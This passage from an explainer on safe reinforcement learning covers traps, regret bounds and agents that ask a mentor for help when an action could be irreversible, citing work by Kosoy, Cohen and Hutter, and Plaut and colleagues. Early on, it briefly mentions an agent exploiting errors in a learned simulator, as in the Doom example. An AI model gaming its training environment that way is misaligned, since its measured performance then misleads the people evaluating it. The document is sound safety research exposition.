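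Estimates of the failure rate also leave out failures that never occur in the simulator. Suppose a robot fails once in a million simulated runs, but the simulator has no wet tiles, and one real run in 10,000 ends in a fall on them. The true failure rate is then about 100 times the estimate. Importance sampling can correct for testing some situations too often, but not for a situation the simulator never produces.

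The problem is worse if the simulator is a learned model, because the agent may have learned to exploit the model's errors, as the Doom agent did by preventing fireballs in the simulation. A second, independently built simulator can reveal errors unique to the first, but not omissions that both share.

Real trials can reveal shared omissions, but the 3/n bound applies to them too, so after 3,000 real runs without a fall, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If a fall would destroy the robot or injure someone, even one failure during testing is unacceptable.

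### Two buttons

No learning method can guarantee success if a mistake is permanent and nothing observed beforehand gives a clue. Suppose an agent faces two buttons. One gives 1 point each time the agent presses it. The other is fatal, and after pressing it the agent receives nothing for the rest of the task. The left button is fatal in one possible world and the right button is fatal in the other, and the two worlds look the same until the agent presses a button.

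Theorists measure a learner by its regret, which is the total reward of the best policy minus the learner's own. A low-regret, or no-regret, guarantee means that average regret per step falls towards zero as the task gets longer, whichever world the learner is in.

If the agent presses the left button first with probability $q$, its expected regret over $T$ steps is at least $qT$ in the world where that button is fatal and at least $(1-q)T$ in the other. These bounds add up to $T$, so in at least one world the regret is at least $T/2$, an average of at least one half per step however long the task is. Waiting doesn't help, since every step without a press also loses a point.

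Adding a harmless third button that gives half a point would let the agent survive in both worlds. But an agent that always presses it earns half a point less per step than the best policy, so its average regret is still one half. Trying the other buttons for a higher reward risks catastrophe, so no strategy guarantees low regret in both worlds.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives essentially this example and calls the fatal state a trap, which here means any state that permanently reduces the reward the agent can get, with or without an opponent. Planning with a learned model doesn't avoid the problem. If the training data contains no press of either button, the model's prediction is a guess that depends on how the network generalises, and a deeper search still relies on that guess.

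Most low-regret guarantees assume that the agent can't be trapped permanently, either because it can always get back to a good state or because the environment resets after each episode. Another approach judges the agent only on how well it acts from its current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that, under this approach, an agent that has already taken a fatal action counts as optimal because no later action makes any difference.

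Algorithms designed under these assumptions can be dangerous when the assumptions don't hold. Kosoy notes that algorithms built to achieve low regret in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. Suppose an agent picks one of ten actions at random in 1% of its steps, and one action is always fatal. It has a 63% chance of taking the fatal action within 1,000 steps and is almost certain to take it within 10,000.

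### A mentor who knows the safe actions

An advisor can solve the two-button problem with a single demonstration. In Kosoy's setting, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor and watch what happens. The advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action. If the advisor presses the left button, the agent can rule out the world in which that button is fatal.

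The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It repeatedly samples a hypothesis according to its current probability and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe under all of them and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it asks the advisor to act. The agent also discards hypotheses that become very improbable, which leaves a small risk of discarding the true one.

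Kosoy proves that regret grows at most as the 3/4 power of the planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the number of requests roughly as the 1/4 power. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the bound on total regret grows 1,000-fold and the number of requests about tenfold. The agent can also become much better than its advisor, even if the advisor chooses among the safe actions at random. But the theorem covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses.

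*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows a far larger range of possible worlds, including ones where what happens next can depend on the whole history. Its agent assigns a probability to each world model. It takes the most probable models until they cover a set share of the total probability, then picks the policy whose worst-case value across those models is highest.

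For example, suppose the agent considers three models, with probabilities of 70%, 27% and 3%. Pressing a button is worth 1 under the first and 0 under the other two, while waiting is worth 0.4 under all three. An agent that maximises the average value presses the button, because pressing averages 0.7 and waiting averages 0.4. A pessimistic agent that has to cover 95% of the probability includes the first two models. Pressing then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent waits.

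Such an agent would explore very little on its own. It therefore hands decisions to its mentor, and is more likely to do so the more it estimates the mentor might gain. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's and that the probability of handing over a decision falls to zero.

Their safety theorem covers only events that have not yet happened. For any such event in a chosen class, the designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that, with a probability as close to 1 as they like, it will never cause the event unless the mentor has caused it first. The designers don't have to describe the event to the agent, so the theorem can cover failures that nobody knows how to specify.

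### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

An agent in the real world may never see the same state twice, so it has to judge whether a new state is close enough to one it has asked a mentor about. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) bases its method on an assumption called local generalization. Under this assumption, if a mentor recommends an action in one state, taking it in another state increases the risk of catastrophe by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two.

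Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent can still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the share of steps in which it asks a mentor for help shrinks toward zero, even if the mentor would never cause one. The proof divides the possible states into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one section gives no information about the next.

Suppose a million steps are spread evenly over 10,000 sections of a line of length 1, with $L = 1$. In each section, the wrong action adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000. If the agent has asked about 1,000 of the sections and guesses in the rest, it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. Each mistake adds little risk, but together they leave the agent with only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

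The result changes if the mentor's policy is simple enough that an ordinary learner could learn to predict the mentor's actions with few errors in a setting where mistakes are harmless. The agent then follows such a learner by default, but asks for help whenever the current state is too far from every state in which the mentor recommended the action the agent is about to take. The learner makes few mistakes, and the distance rule limits the harm from each one. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approach zero as the task gets longer.

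The 2024 paper dealt only with avoiding catastrophe, which an agent might do without achieving anything useful. In its sequel, Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent can also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor in environments with infinitely many possible states, irreversible mistakes and no resets. They know of no earlier low-regret guarantee under these conditions.

The guarantee can take extremely long to become useful. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the bounds on both the added risk and the share of steps with a request shrink as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions in the state description. After a million steps, this factor is about 3% for one dimension, 53% for ten and 93% for a hundred. With ten dimensions, it takes $10^{33}$ steps to reach 3%. These are worst-case bounds, so an agent may do much better in practice.

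### Does this only shift the burden?

One objection is that these methods rely on a mentor who already avoids the unknown danger, a prior that includes the true world, or a distance measure that shows when a state is unfamiliar, rather than discovering the danger themselves. Kosoy accepts that the agent needs prior knowledge but doesn't consider this a strong assumption, since people already have the knowledge for any task they can do themselves. This knowledge is difficult to transfer to the algorithm because much of it is intuitive and hard to write down, which makes learning from a person attractive.

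This reply is weaker for tasks that no person has mastered, or for dangers that people don't know about either. Plaut and colleagues guarantee the agent's performance only relative to its mentor's, so the agent can be as careless as its mentor. If the mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one, and an agent that matched it perfectly would do no better. Plaut and colleagues answer that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better not to build the application.

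Cohen and Hutter raise a related problem with mentors who watch an agent and step in when necessary. A mentor who would never cause a complicated disaster by accident may still fail to recognise the sequence of actions that leads to it. In Cohen and Hutter's design, the mentor only chooses actions and never has to judge the agent's plans, and the protection comes from the agent's pessimism.

That makes the result depend more on the prior. The theorem requires the true world to be among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter reply that the set can include every computable world, which makes the assumption almost harmless. With a set that large, however, nobody can carry out the calculation in general. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep the agent cautious, and that any progress in approximate Bayesian reasoning will help.

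Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian calculations for this reason, but their method needs a suitable measure of distance. In an example from their 2025 paper, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a good description of the state would have to place the two far apart. The agent only has to measure how far a state is from the ones it has asked about, which the researchers consider easier than building the full description, though still far from trivial.

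Distance in latent space can fail to reveal a danger if the encoder leaves it out, as it left out the block in the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues. An agent that measured distance in that space would classify a dangerous scene as familiar and wouldn't ask for help.
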